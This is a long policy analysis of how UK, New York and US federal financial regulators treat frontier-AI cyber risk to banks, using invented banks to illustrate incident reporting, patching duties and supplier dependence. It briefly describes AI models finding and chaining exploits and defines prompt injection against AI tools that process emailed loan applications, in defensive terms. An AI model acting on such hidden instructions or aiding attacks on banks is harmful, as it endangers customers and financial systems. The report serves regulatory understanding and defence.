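The main guidance for banks and insurers is the PRA's supervisory statement SS2/21 on outsourcing and third-party risk. The PRA updated it in March 2026 alongside the new reporting rules (Sidley, *UK Operational Incident and Third-Party Reporting Rules*, 2026). The PRA expects a firm to assess a supplier before signing a contract, secure rights to information and audit, control the use of subcontractors and plan for the end of the arrangement. That plan has to cover a "stressed exit", in which the supplier fails or the service stops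 without an orderly handover.

These expectations are hard to apply to frontier AI. A bank can inspect a data centre, but an audit of a model would not reliably show which attacks it will miss. The bank may also buy the model through a cloud company, so its contract is with that company while another business decides when to change or retire the model. The bank can at least test each new version on its own systems before relying on it, and limit the source code and network plans it sends to the supplier.

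### Whether the Treasury could designate an AI developer

None of the nine designations is for developing a frontier model, although Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop or sell AI models. If a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the regulators may be able to examine whether Amazon's platform is reliable, provided they count it as a systemic service, but they have no such power over Anthropic.

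The statutory test does not exclude AI developers. The FCA's *Critical third parties* includes technology and data services among those that could qualify. But as of December 2026, the facts make the test difficult for an AI developer to meet. In July, only a few banks in Britain had access to Claude Mythos, and payments would have continued if it had become unavailable. A developer would meet the test much more easily if most large banks let its models block intruders on live systems or decide which payments to release.

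The best reason to designate a developer early is that banks can adopt a model much faster than they can replace a data centre. By the time a failure could clearly threaten financial stability, dozens of firms might have built their defences around the same product. Designation would give regulators information about the developer's security and require the developer to warn banks of serious incidents. It would also satisfy the other half of the Treasury Committee's recommendation that the Treasury designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

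But designation would not address the threat that has worried the authorities most this year, which is criminals using AI models to attack banks. The regime covers services to financial firms, so a designated OpenAI would have to keep its service to banks resilient but would have no duty under these rules to prevent such attacks. A developer might also decide that British banks bring in too little money to justify the extra oversight, and banks might prepare less carefully for a failure if they believed the regulators had the developer under control.

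Ease of replacement also matters, because a bank that can switch models in an afternoon depends less on any one developer. It can only switch that quickly if it has already tested the alternative.

The case for designating a developer now is fairly weak, but it could strengthen quickly. The FCA (2026) expects its new data to help identify potential critical third parties, but the data only start to arrive in March 2027, after the Treasury Committee's deadline. Until then, the regulators can ask the largest banks which models they use and for what.

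### The model withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and access returned on 1 July. Crisanto and colleagues describe those who lost access as foreign users, which would include British banks, but this doesn't show that any of those banks lost a defence they relied on. The few banks in Britain that had Claude Mythos in July were mainly branches of American banks, and the directive's terms would have determined whether those branches counted as foreign users.

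The case is still useful for planning because it was a stressed exit in which the supplier had neither failed nor chosen to leave. A 90-day notice period in the contract would not have helped, since Anthropic had to obey US law. UK designation might have produced better warnings and a plan for ending the service, but it would not have helped much because British regulators cannot suspend a US export order.

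What a bank needed in reserve for those 19 days depended on what the model did.

| Task the model performed | How long the bank could wait | What it needed in reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the bank's code for flaws | Weeks | Conventional scanners, and a record of what the model had already searched |
| Choosing which flaws to fix first | A few days | A second model tested on the bank's systems, and engineers who could rank payment flaws by hand |
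| Detecting and blocking intruders | Minutes | A separate system already running |

The invented bank could have coped well without new discoveries, since its backlog of 1,280 vulnerabilities already amounted to 32 days of work. Losing the ranking would have caused problems sooner, because the engineers might have spent those 19 days fixing the room-booking system while a flaw in the payment ledger went unfixed.

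A model from another American developer would have been a good backup under an order aimed at Anthropic alone, but useless under one covering every leading American model. A bank can protect itself against the wider order by keeping an open-weight model on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. That model would probably be some months behind the best, though still much better than none for ranking flaws, and the bank would need the hardware and staff to run it.

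Under SS2/21, the bank should also test its exit plan. It could turn off its main model for a weekend without warning the security team, then count the alerts the team missed and measure how long the replacement took to start.

### The reporting rules from March 2027

The FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England published their final reporting policies on 18 March 2026. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) confirms that the policies apply from 18 March 2027. Until then, firms report under older duties, chiefly the FCA's Principle 11, which requires a firm to tell the regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. Firms must judge for themselves what that covers, so two banks could disagree about whether to report the same outage.

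The new rules cover nearly every authorised firm, along with payment service providers, investment exchanges, trade repositories and credit rating agencies, according to RegAlert (2026). A&O Shearman's *UK regulators final policy on operational incident and third-party reporting* (2026) explains that a firm will make one submission through the FCA's Connect system, whichever regulators need it. The firm may still have separate duties to other authorities under data protection law and, for some groups, DORA (Morgan Lewis, *Looking Ahead*, 2026).

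Whether a firm must report an incident depends on the harm it does or could do, regardless of its cause. In its December 2024 consultation, the FCA proposed that firms report any incident that met at least one of three thresholds: intolerable harm to consumers, a risk to market integrity or confidence, or a risk to the soundness of the firm or others in the market. A bank that stopped intruders before they affected any service or data would therefore usually not have to report the incident.

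About 90% of the firms that only the FCA regulates will complete a short form. Larger or more important firms have to report in phases, and this group includes payment providers, according to Shah's *New operational incident reporting rules for payment service providers*. Under the consultation proposals, the initial report would give the basic facts, later reports would record significant changes, and the final report would cover the root cause and lessons. The initial report would be due within 24 hours of the firm deciding that a threshold had been met, and the final report normally within 30 working days of the incident being resolved. Firms preparing for March should take their deadlines from the final rules and the accompanying guidance, FG26/3.

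The other half of the package covers material third-party arrangements, those whose failure could seriously harm clients, the firm or the financial system. Firms in scope must notify regulators of these arrangements and keep a register of them in a standard format. The consultation proposed annual updates and limited this duty to a narrower group of mostly larger firms. The duty extends beyond traditional outsourcing. A bank that buys access to an AI model would have to register the arrangement if losing the model could cause that level of harm, even though the purchase may not count as outsourcing.

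Suppliers were linked to more than 40% of the incidents reported in 2025, according to Financial Reporter's *FCA confirms new incident reporting and third party rules* (2026). If forty firms list the same payment software company as a supplier, the regulators can see that shared dependence before the company fails. They may still miss an open-source library that many firms use, because no firm has a contract for it.

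### Whether a report would reveal the use of AI

Incident reports will be a poor guide to how often attackers use AI, as the invented bank's 32-hour outage shows. If payments stop at 9 a.m. on Monday and the bank decides at noon that the incident is reportable, a 24-hour deadline makes the initial report due at noon on Tuesday, while staff are still rebuilding the ledger. They know that payments have stopped and that somebody corrupted the data, but they may not yet know how the intruder got in.

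Even the final report may not show whether an AI agent carried out the attack. The bank's logs record logins, commands and network connections, and a skilled person with an ordinary script can produce many of the same entries as an AI agent. Investigators might find the agent's instructions on a compromised server, or notice hundreds of varied attempts at a speed no person could manage, but a careful attacker would run the model elsewhere and leave less evidence. Firms that file only the short form may never send regulators the results of a long investigation.

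If an incident form asked whether the attacker used AI, many of the answers would therefore be guesses. Regulators would learn more by asking when the attacker first got in, gained administrator access and caused damage. If the typical time between these steps fell from nine days to nine hours across fifty reports, banks would need faster defences whether or not anyone could prove that a model was responsible. Reports of near misses would also help, but most near misses fall below the reporting thresholds.

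In a lecture at the University of Zurich on 9 November 2026, Andrew Bailey called for better systems for reporting and monitoring AI incidents and more testing of models before and after release, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey Sees AI Aiding UK Activity* (2026). EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026) adds that he thought testing might show that people need more ways to intervene in AI systems. His proposals were about AI models themselves, not the disruption at financial firms that the March 2027 rules cover.

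Incident reports from banks and AI developers would work best together. A bank sees the damage but often not the tool used, while a developer may see a customer using its model to attack a network without knowing whose network it is. Matching times and technical details could connect the two reports. The UK has no general duty on developers to report such misuse. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's AI rules. Even with such a duty, developers would have nothing to report if an attacker ran an open-weight model on private machines.

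## New York's cybersecurity regulation and its frontier AI letters

The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) adopted its cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, in 2017. Since then, financial firms in New York have had to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. British firms will start filing standard incident reports in March 2027. The New York regulation also covers logins, patching, suppliers and backups, in more detail than the UK's resilience rules. On 21 May 2026, NYDFS issued two letters on how firms should respond to frontier AI under the regulation.

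### Why a state regulator matters nationally

A US bank has either a federal or a state charter. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), but many of these are small, and some of the largest banks, including JPMorgan Chase, have federal charters. New York is unusual because so much of the financial industry operates there. NYDFS supervises state-chartered banks such as Goldman Sachs Bank USA, the New York branches of foreign banks such as Barclays, insurers that sell policies in the state, and virtual-currency firms that hold its "BitLicense".

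All of these are covered entities, the regulation's term for the firms it binds. Mondaq's *New York DFS Finalizes Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulations* quotes the definition, which includes anyone who needs a licence, charter or similar permission under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws, even if another agency also regulates them. Part 500 applies to a London bank's New York branch, although the FCA's resilience chapter does not cover a New York bank's London branch. If the London bank runs a single network for all its offices, it may find it easier to meet New York's standard everywhere than to build a separate system for its New York branch.

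Other regulators have also modelled rules on the regulation. NYDFS's presentation *Amended Cybersecurity Regulation* (2024) lists several, including the Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule, which covers many lenders and other financial firms that are not banks. The commission acknowledged the New York regulation's influence when it proposed changes to the Safeguards Rule in 2019.

### The duties that an AI-driven attack engages

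Part 500 is a binding rule. The superintendent, who heads NYDFS, issued the latest major changes in the *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), using powers in the state's financial services, banking and insurance laws. The last of the new duties took effect on 1 November 2025.

| Duty | Section | What the firm must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 500.9 | Review and update it at least yearly, and after a material change in cyber risk |
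| Penetration testing | 500.5(a)(1) | Test from inside and outside the network at least yearly |
| Scanning | 500.5(a)(2) | Scan automatically, as often as the risk assessment indicates |
| Remediation | 500.5(c) | Fix vulnerabilities in a timely way, giving priority to the riskiest |
| Access | 500.7 and 500.12 | Limit users to the access they need, and require multi-factor login |
| Software development | 500.8 | Use secure practices for in-house software and assess software from outside |
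| Suppliers | 500.11 | Keep written policies for the security of systems and data that suppliers hold or can reach |
| Asset inventory | 500.13(a) | Keep a complete and accurate list of systems |
| Incident response and continuity | 500.16 | Write plans, test them yearly and test restoring from backups |
| Incident notice | 500.17(a) | Tell NYDFS within 72 hours |
| Annual certification | 500.17(b) | File by 15 April for the previous calendar year |
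| Extortion payment | 500.17(c) | Tell NYDFS within 24 hours of paying |

The largest firms, called Class A companies, have further duties, such as independent audits and software that monitors individual machines for signs of an intruder. A company is in Class A if it has at least $20 million in annual revenue from New York and, counting its affiliates, more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

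Several duties have fixed minimums, which do not change when attackers improve. A bank that ran its yearly penetration test in March 2026 met the minimum for that year, although Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April and the Astra models later. Other duties depend on the circumstances. The regulation sets no number of days for fixing a vulnerability, and the firm's own risk assessment determines how often it must scan.

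The inventory must record each system's owner, location, sensitivity, recovery time objective and end-of-support date. A bank can use it to find which machines run a flawed product and which will soon stop receiving patches, though a list of systems can still omit the open-source libraries inside them.

Multi-factor authentication limits what an AI agent can do with a stolen password. The continuity duties matter once an agent gets in. Firms must protect their backups from alteration and show that they can restore critical data and systems from them. Part 500 sets no maximum length for an outage, so each firm chooses the recovery times in its inventory.

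### Reporting an attack

Suppose the invented bank from the earlier sections has a New York charter. Payments stop at 9 a.m. on Monday, and at noon the bank determines that it has had a reportable incident. The 72-hour limit expires at noon on Thursday, 43 hours after payments resume. Waiting until then could still violate the rule, because the bank has to report "as promptly as possible" and within 72 hours at most.

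If the bank pays the attacker, it must tell NYDFS within 24 hours. Within 30 days it must also explain in writing why the payment was necessary, which alternatives it considered and how it checked that the payment was lawful under US sanctions. NYDFS added these requirements in 2023, along with a duty to report ransomware, according to Mondaq's *NYDFS Finalizes Second Amendment to Its Cybersecurity Regulation*.

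The 72-hour reporting duty also covers incidents at a firm's suppliers if the harm to the firm is serious enough. An attack on one software company could therefore require many banks to report to NYDFS at once. A bank usually does not have to report an intruder it stops before any serious harm occurs.

A firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer (CISO) must both sign the annual certification, according to Mondaq. They either certify that the firm materially complied during the previous calendar year or acknowledge that it did not. The filing due on 15 April 2027 will be the first to cover a year in which Mythos existed and NYDFS had warned firms about such models.

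### The October 2024 letter and the letters of May 2026

NYDFS had already written to firms about AI on 16 October 2024. PYMNTS's *NYDFS Issues Guidance for Combatting AI-Enabled Cybersecurity Risks* described the letter as help for firms dealing with cyber risks from AI. NYDFS was mainly worried about deception, such as a phone call in a cloned voice that persuades an employee to send money or reveal a password. The letter also covered faster attacks, theft of the data that firms collect for AI, and risks from suppliers. NYDFS advised firms to use overlapping controls, so that if one failed, another would still work.

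The May 2026 AI advisory is narrower. It concerns models that make it much faster to find and exploit flaws, according to Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026). NYDFS addressed it to CISOs and noted that some of these models were "not yet broadly available" but might be soon. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra fifteen weeks after the advisory.

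NYDFS issued the advisory alongside general guidance for a "heightened cybersecurity threat environment", in which cyber risks are "significantly elevated" and therefore likely to affect a firm's systems, data or operations. A war or the release of a frontier model could create such an environment. Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* counts 20 measures in the guidance: nine to reduce the attack surface, six to improve detection and readiness, and five on resilience and response.

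In the advisory, NYDFS refers CISOs to all the guidance's measures on attack surface and detection but to only one of its five on resilience, which is to review and test recovery procedures. If an attacker corrupted a bank's ledger, the bank would also need the guidance's advice on testing whether backups are intact and how quickly it can restore them. Part 500 already requires some of this, even though the advisory leaves it out.

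### What the May letters recommend

#### Legacy systems

NYDFS asks firms to consider replacing systems that are old or that their vendors no longer support. In *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks from Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues (2026) suggest bringing existing replacement plans forward. A bank's inventory has to include the date when support for each system ends, so the bank would find it hard to claim it didn't know in advance.

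#### Vulnerability management

Under the guidance, firms should reassess how they judge the danger of known vulnerabilities and whether they need to find and fix them faster. The guidance emphasizes "known exploited vulnerabilities", particularly in systems exposed to the internet. Prioritizing these is a sensible way to choose among thousands of flaws, and the US government publishes a catalogue of them. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after somebody has found evidence of an attack. If a model can write a working attack within hours of a patch's release, a bank that waits for the catalogue may be among the first victims. Banks need to rank some flaws by how easily a model could exploit them and what they would expose.

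#### Secure coding

NYDFS recommends extra testing of AI-generated code, including human oversight, before a firm uses it. This limits how much time AI can save. If a model wrote all 40 of the invented bank's daily fixes and an engineer needed half an hour to review each one, the reviews would take 20 hours a day and require three engineers. At 86 fixes a day, the rate the bank needed to keep up with new vulnerabilities, they would require six.

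Firms should also validate inputs before running scripts or processes. Alston & Bird reads this advice as protection against code injection, in which an attacker types commands into a field meant for data such as a customer's name. Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026), a blog post from Norton Rose Fulbright, adds prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI tool will read. A bank that uses AI to process emailed loan applications faces both risks, and prompt injection is harder to block because the instructions can look like ordinary English.

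#### Suppliers

NYDFS advises firms to map their dependencies, including important companies further down the supply chain, to check third-party code and to agree who is responsible for fixing what. American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk* reports that NYDFS stressed in an earlier letter on suppliers, in October 2025, that banks remain "ultimately accountable" for these risks. Ropes & Gray's *NYDFS regulated entities face stronger cybersecurity regulations* (2026) reports that NYDFS suggested some contract terms on subjects Part 500 does not regulate, such as the disclosure of subcontractors and the acceptable use and training of AI.

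In September 2026 NYDFS told firms to find out where several critical functions depend on one provider. Its earlier guidance on vendors did not cover this, according to Pape (2026) in *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure*. For example, a bank might buy customer login, fraud checks and sanctions screening from three companies that all run on the same cloud.

### Whether the letters can change what the law requires

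NYDFS stated in both May letters that they impose no new requirements, much as the UK authorities did in their statement six days earlier. New York's State Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. Explanatory statements are exempt only because they have no legal effect of their own. NYDFS therefore cannot penalise a bank simply for ignoring the letters, and would have to show that the bank broke Part 500.

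However, Part 500's requirements depend partly on a firm's risks. Sidley explains that section 500.9(a) requires a firm to update its risk assessment whenever "a change in the business or technology" materially changes its cyber risk, and that sections 500.2(b) and 500.3 require it to base its security programme and policies on that assessment. If frontier AI materially increases a bank's risk, the bank has to revise its assessment and, if the new assessment shows this is needed, its programme. A repair schedule that used to comply may therefore no longer do so, even though the regulation has not changed.

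The first step is the most doubtful, because a bank could argue that "a change in the business or technology" means a change in its own business or technology, such as a move to a cloud provider. On this reading, a new OpenAI model would not require the bank to update its assessment before the annual review. The section's other requirements make this reading hard to defend. The bank must also update its assessment "as reasonably necessary", and the assessment must allow it to revise its controls in response to "technological developments and evolving threats".

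NYDFS clearly prefers the broader reading. In 2023 it declined to add a section on AI to Part 500 but said that it expected firms to cover AI-related risks in their assessments, according to Sidley. Its May guidance gave frontier models as an example of developments that "materially change cybersecurity risks", which closely follows the wording of section 500.9(a). On 10 September it issued guidance on the scope and frequency of risk assessments, according to MLex's *New York DFS issues new cybersecurity guidance on risk assessments* (2026). Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reported that the regulator cited the launch of powerful AI models as the kind of development that can require an updated assessment. A court would not have to accept NYDFS's reading, but a bank that wanted to challenge it would have to oppose its own supervisor.

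Even on the broader reading, a firm only has to reconsider its risks and act on what it finds. Part 500 lets a firm accept a risk as well as reduce it, so a firm might decide after an honest review that its existing schedule is good enough. Because its duties depend on its own findings, a firm also has some incentive to understate its risks. NYDFS can examine the assessment, and after May 2026 it could easily fault one that never mentions frontier AI.

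### One bank that updates its assessment and one that does not

Two more invented banks, Albany and Buffalo, both finished their annual risk assessments in February 2026. Both scan their internet-facing systems every 30 days and then allow 30 days to fix severe flaws, so a severe flaw could stay open for 60 days.

Albany revises its assessment in June and concludes that attackers may exploit a new flaw within two days. It starts scanning daily and allows three days to fix severe flaws in internet-facing systems, cutting the longest exposure to four days. It keeps the 30-day limit for isolated internal machines because an attacker would struggle to reach them. One old loan system no longer receives patches, so Albany isolates it, sets aside money to replace it by 2028 and records why it cannot move sooner.

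Buffalo's managers read the letters and note that they impose no requirements. They decide to wait for the next assessment in February 2027 and don't record why.

In October the maker of a file-transfer program that both banks use releases a patch for a severe flaw. Albany installs it on the third day. An attacker exploits the flaw at Buffalo on the tenth day, a week before the bank's next scan.

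Buffalo followed its written policy, but NYDFS could argue that the policy was out of date. It could cite section 500.9(a), because Buffalo did not update its risk assessment, and section 500.5, because monthly scans and a 30-day limit were too slow for the risk. If Buffalo's chief executive and CISO certify compliance for 2026, the certification could become a third problem. Buffalo's best defence is that its annual review was not yet due and that nothing in 2026 had materially changed its risk. That defence was plausible in early June but weak by October, after the September guidance on risk assessments and months of warnings from other authorities.

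Suppose instead that the patch fails Albany's tests and an attacker gets in on the fifth day. Albany's documents show that it considered two days dangerous and then missed its three-day limit. Under section 500.20, a single failure to meet an obligation is a violation. A cynical lawyer might conclude that Buffalo reduced its legal risk by writing nothing down.

That would probably be a mistake. Albany can show that its schedule was reasonable, that its test found a real fault in the patch and, if it isolated the server while engineers worked, that it tried to limit the danger. NYDFS must consider good faith when it sets a penalty. But adopting a three-day limit without the staff to meet it would have been foolish, because Albany would have created proof of a breach every week. The sensible course is to choose a limit that reflects the threat, pay for the staff to meet it and record each exception.

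The argument is weaker for the smallest firms. A covered entity with fewer than 20 employees and contractors, for instance, qualifies for a limited exemption from several sections, including 500.5 on vulnerability management. It still has to assess its risks, control access and oversee suppliers, so a changed threat can require it to change how it does these things. But NYDFS could not use section 500.5 to accuse it of patching too slowly. Greenberg Traurig points out that NYDFS still addressed both letters to firms with exemptions, which makes sense for advice on good practice.

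### Where the law firms differ

Sidley and Greenberg Traurig differ in emphasis on how the recommendations relate to Part 500. Sidley match each of the advisory's four main areas to an existing duty and describe the individual recommendations as inputs to the risk assessment. Greenberg Traurig stress that NYDFS says the guidance goes beyond the regulation's minimum "in some instances" but does not identify them, so each firm has to work out which they are. Both can be right, because a recommendation can fall within an area Part 500 already covers and still exceed its minimum.

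| Recommendation | Nearest existing duty | Does it go further? |
|---|---|---|
| Review repair times and shorten them if needed | Timely remediation (500.5) | No, if the firm's risk has risen |
| Use login methods that resist phishing | Multi-factor login (500.12) | Yes, since weaker methods can comply |
| Have people oversee AI-generated code | Secure development (500.8) | Partly, since 500.8 doesn't mention human review |
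| Map important downstream providers | Supplier policies (500.11) | Probably, for companies the firm has no contract with |

Another difference is how long the extra measures should last. Alston & Bird describe them as steps beyond the minimum "during periods of heightened risk", which implies that a firm could relax them later. Data Protection Report predicts that each new model will raise the threat until heightened risk becomes normal. This is more convincing for frontier AI, because a war may end but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Firms should therefore treat measures such as faster patching as permanent costs, since a bank can't keep cancelling holidays and patching around the clock for years as it might for a month.

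Alvarez and colleagues call the letters "an urgent call to action", and Data Protection Report advises firms to look for gaps promptly and not wait for the annual review. BPS Law's *New York DFS Issues Alert on Heightened Cybersecurity Threat Environment* goes further and says that covered entities "must" evaluate how frontier AI tools fit into their systems and their vendors' risk profiles. That overstates the guidance, in which NYDFS wrote "should consider". "Must" is more accurate as a description of section 500.9(a), at least for a firm whose risk has materially changed.

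The law firms agree more about what examiners will do. In *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine expects examiners to ask whether a regulated firm's latest risk assessment covers AI-driven attacks and led to concrete action, whether the firm has shortened its repair times, and whether it has tested its backups. Sidley adds that NYDFS has cited earlier industry letters in its consent orders. A regulated firm that rejects a recommendation should therefore record why. Albany could readily defend its 30-day limit for isolated machines, but Buffalo would have to reconstruct its reasons after the attack, when they would be less credible.

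### The request for information on AI agents

In early December 2026 NYDFS asked financial firms, AI developers and others about AI agents that deal with consumers. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used in* (2026) reports that the questions cover uses, benefits and risks; data and training; agents' actions and the controls on them; and the cybersecurity risks that agents pose. Consumers already use agents to compare products, make purchases and manage their money, and firms use them for advice and customer service. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent, said in June that NYDFS wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows.

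AI agents that act for bank customers make attacks harder to recognise. A bank can now treat hundreds of rapid, automated requests to an account as suspicious, but if millions of customers send agents to check balances and pay bills, much of the legitimate traffic will look the same. If the bank lets agents in, it may admit a criminal's agent with a stolen password, but blocking them will frustrate customers. Section 500.12 requires multi-factor login for "any individual" who accesses a firm's systems, which is hard to apply when software acts for the individual. A customer who gives an agent both the password and access to the phone that receives login codes defeats the purpose of two factors.

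The questions on controls and cybersecurity suggest that NYDFS may eventually expect firms to identify agents, limit what each one can do and ask customers to confirm risky payments. An industry letter is the most likely first step, because Asrow spoke of developing "clear expectations" and NYDFS has used letters for each of its earlier steps on AI and cybersecurity. Changing Part 500 would take much longer. The last major amendment took 16 months, from the first draft in July 2022 to the final version in November 2023.

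NYDFS may also gain oversight of the companies that build the models. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that amendments to the state's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law, give the department power to make and enforce rules for large developers. It could then ask a bank how an agent got into its systems and the developer how the agent behaved.

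## US federal bank regulators and frontier AI

Most banks with a New York charter also have a federal supervisor, and the largest American banks answer mainly to federal agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that have joined it, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises most other state-chartered banks.

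US federal banking law has no single operational resilience rule. A British bank can find most of its resilience duties in one chapter of a rulebook, but an American bank has to gather them from several sources, and some of the most relevant texts are not binding.

| Instrument | Force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and soundness standards | Binding | Internal controls and information systems that suit the bank's size and risks |
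| Information security standards | Binding | Protection of customer information |
| Computer-security incident notification rule | Binding | Notice to regulators within 36 hours, and notice from suppliers to banks |
| Bank Service Company Act | Binding | Federal examination of services that suppliers perform for banks |
| Sound practices paper, 2020 | Guidance | Operational resilience at the largest banks |
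| Third-party risk guidance, 2023 | Guidance | Choosing and overseeing suppliers |
| Model risk guidance, 2026 | Guidance | Traditional statistical models and simpler AI |

### The binding standards

The two sets of standards are enforceable under section 39 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, although they have the word "guidelines" in their titles. An agency can demand a plan from a bank that falls short, and can order changes if the bank does not produce an acceptable plan or follow it. The OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), an annual report to Congress, sets out the version for national banks. The Federal Reserve (2025) described near-identical standards for the banks it supervises.

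The information security standards are the more useful of the two against an AI-driven attack. They require a bank to protect customer information against "any anticipated threats or hazards" and to adjust its security programme as technology and threats change. By December 2026, the OCC had told banks that AI enables "rapid vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A bank would then have found it hard to argue, as it might have in 2024, that it could not anticipate an AI agent that finds and exploits flaws by itself. The bank's duty expands as threats increase, much as it does under New York's Part 500, but the standards give far less detail about what a bank must do.

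These standards protect information and deal only indirectly with keeping services running. An attacker who corrupts a payment ledger clearly threatens the integrity of customer information. If the attacker instead shuts down the servers for two days but leaves the data intact, an examiner would have to rely more on the general safety and soundness standards, which require adequate internal controls but set no maximum outage.

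Another set of OCC standards covers how large national banks govern their risks. It applies to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but in December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which only a handful of banks exceed.

### The 36-hour rule and the duty on suppliers

The notification rule is the most precise of the federal duties. A bank must tell its main federal regulator about a serious enough incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that it has occurred. Broadly, an incident qualifies if it has materially disrupted, or is reasonably likely to materially disrupt, services to a large share of customers, a major business line or operations that matter to national financial stability.

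A reportable incident can be an accident as well as an attack. If a hurried patch stops payments for a day, the bank has to report it, so banks that patch faster because of frontier AI may have to report more of their own mistakes.

The invented bank judges its 32-hour outage reportable at noon on Monday. Its federal deadline is midnight at the end of Tuesday, seven hours after payments resume. The UK's proposed deadline would be noon on Tuesday, and New York's is noon on Thursday. A banking group that operates in the UK and the US could owe three reports in three days while its engineers are still looking for how the intruder could get back in.

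Under the same rule, a service provider must notify each affected bank as soon as possible when it determines that an incident has materially disrupted its services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to. A cloud company that realises in the morning that its repairs will last until evening cannot wait four hours to tell the banks it serves.

The rule covers only incidents that cause actual harm, so it does not require a supplier to tell banks about a flaw that nobody has exploited.

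The Bank Service Company Act helps to fill this gap by letting the agencies examine services that outside companies perform for banks. According to the OCC, the agencies choose which suppliers to examine based on how critical the services are, how many banks use them and the total assets involved. Client banks can read the resulting reports. Federal examiners can therefore inspect a supplier without a designation like the one the UK Treasury makes.

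It is uncertain whether the regulators could examine an AI developer in this way. Congress passed the Act in 1962 with companies that sorted cheques and kept accounts in mind. A model that posts transactions to customers' accounts does similar work, unlike one that searches a bank's code for flaws.

### "Critical operations" and "tolerance for disruption"

The closest federal equivalent to the UK rules is *Sound Practices to Strengthen Operational Resilience*, a paper the three agencies published in October 2020. They wrote it for domestic banks with at least $250 billion in assets, and for some with more than $100 billion that do a lot of cross-border or other riskier business. It collects existing rules and guidance without adding requirements.

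The paper uses two terms that resemble the UK's, critical operations and core business lines. Critical operations are those whose failure would threaten US financial stability. The UK's important business services also include those whose disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients, so a medium-sized bank's mobile payments could be an important business service in the UK without being a critical operation in the US. Core business lines are those whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value. This test considers only losses to the bank, so it may not cover a failure that leaves customers unable to pay their rent but costs the bank very little.

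Tolerance for disruption is the amount of disruption a bank is willing to accept, given its risk profile and what its systems can do. The paper suggests that banks use "severe but plausible" scenarios to inform it, a phrase the UK also uses. But a UK impact tolerance depends on when harm to others becomes intolerable and must include a time limit, and banks have a binding duty to stay within the tolerance.

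UK rules do not allow the invented bank to raise its 24-hour tolerance to 36 hours just because it recovers slowly. Under the American paper, the bank could take its own capabilities into account, so it could more easily justify 36 hours. A federal examiner might still think 36 hours unsafe, but would have no equivalent of SYSC 15A.2.9R to cite.

### What the agencies said about frontier AI in 2026

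On 27 April the Treasury held a roundtable on AI, cybersecurity and risk management with banks, insurers, technology firms and regulators. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), participants stressed that they needed AI tools to defend against increasingly sophisticated AI-enabled attacks. They also asked for more consistent incident reporting across agencies, clarity about which incidents to report, and approaches that would not punish firms for reporting promptly. Several firms complained that suppliers may adopt AI tools without telling them. The Treasury asked nothing new of firms and said the discussion would inform recommendations on removing barriers to innovation.

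News reports in April described another meeting, at which Treasury and Federal Reserve leaders warned the heads of large banks about Claude Mythos Preview. The Treasury did not mention that meeting or the model in its readout, so the readout does not confirm the reports. Even if the reports are accurate, a private warning would impose no duty, and banks that were not invited would have had no written version to act on.

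In May the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2026) stated that AI was "significantly transforming the cyber threat landscape" by making attacks faster, larger, more sophisticated and easier to carry out. The OCC advised banks to use multi-factor authentication and timely patching. This advice is sound and fits what the UK's NCSC later found in real attacks, but similar advice was already available to banks in 2020. The OCC also says it does not intend to set policy or interpret rules in this publication.

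The OCC repeated the warning in almost the same words in its annual cybersecurity report in June. More usefully, it said examiners had found problems with systems that were no longer supported, with patch management and with how banks' systems and data fit together, and it cautioned that postponing upgrades can create unwarranted risks. The report's list of cybersecurity guidance and resources contains nothing specific to frontier AI, and its latest entry dates from May 2025.

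The Federal Reserve gave the most direct warning in its annual report on 4 September, the day after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra. According to eWeek's *Fed Warns AI Can Chain Cyber Exploits* (2026), the Fed said frontier models can reportedly find unknown vulnerabilities, write exploits for them and link several flaws into an attack that runs at machine speed. In earlier reports, the Fed had focused on AI that helped attackers with reconnaissance and deceptive emails. In the new report, it also noted that giving defenders controlled access to powerful models could let them fix flaws before attackers find them.

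The Fed attributed its claims about these capabilities to outside researchers and had not tested the models itself. The three agencies had seen no material impact on the financial sector from the threats described in the report. Both points make the warning more cautious than the UK's joint statement in May. But the Fed's report came out before the NCSC's warning about real attacks and the Zero Energy results.

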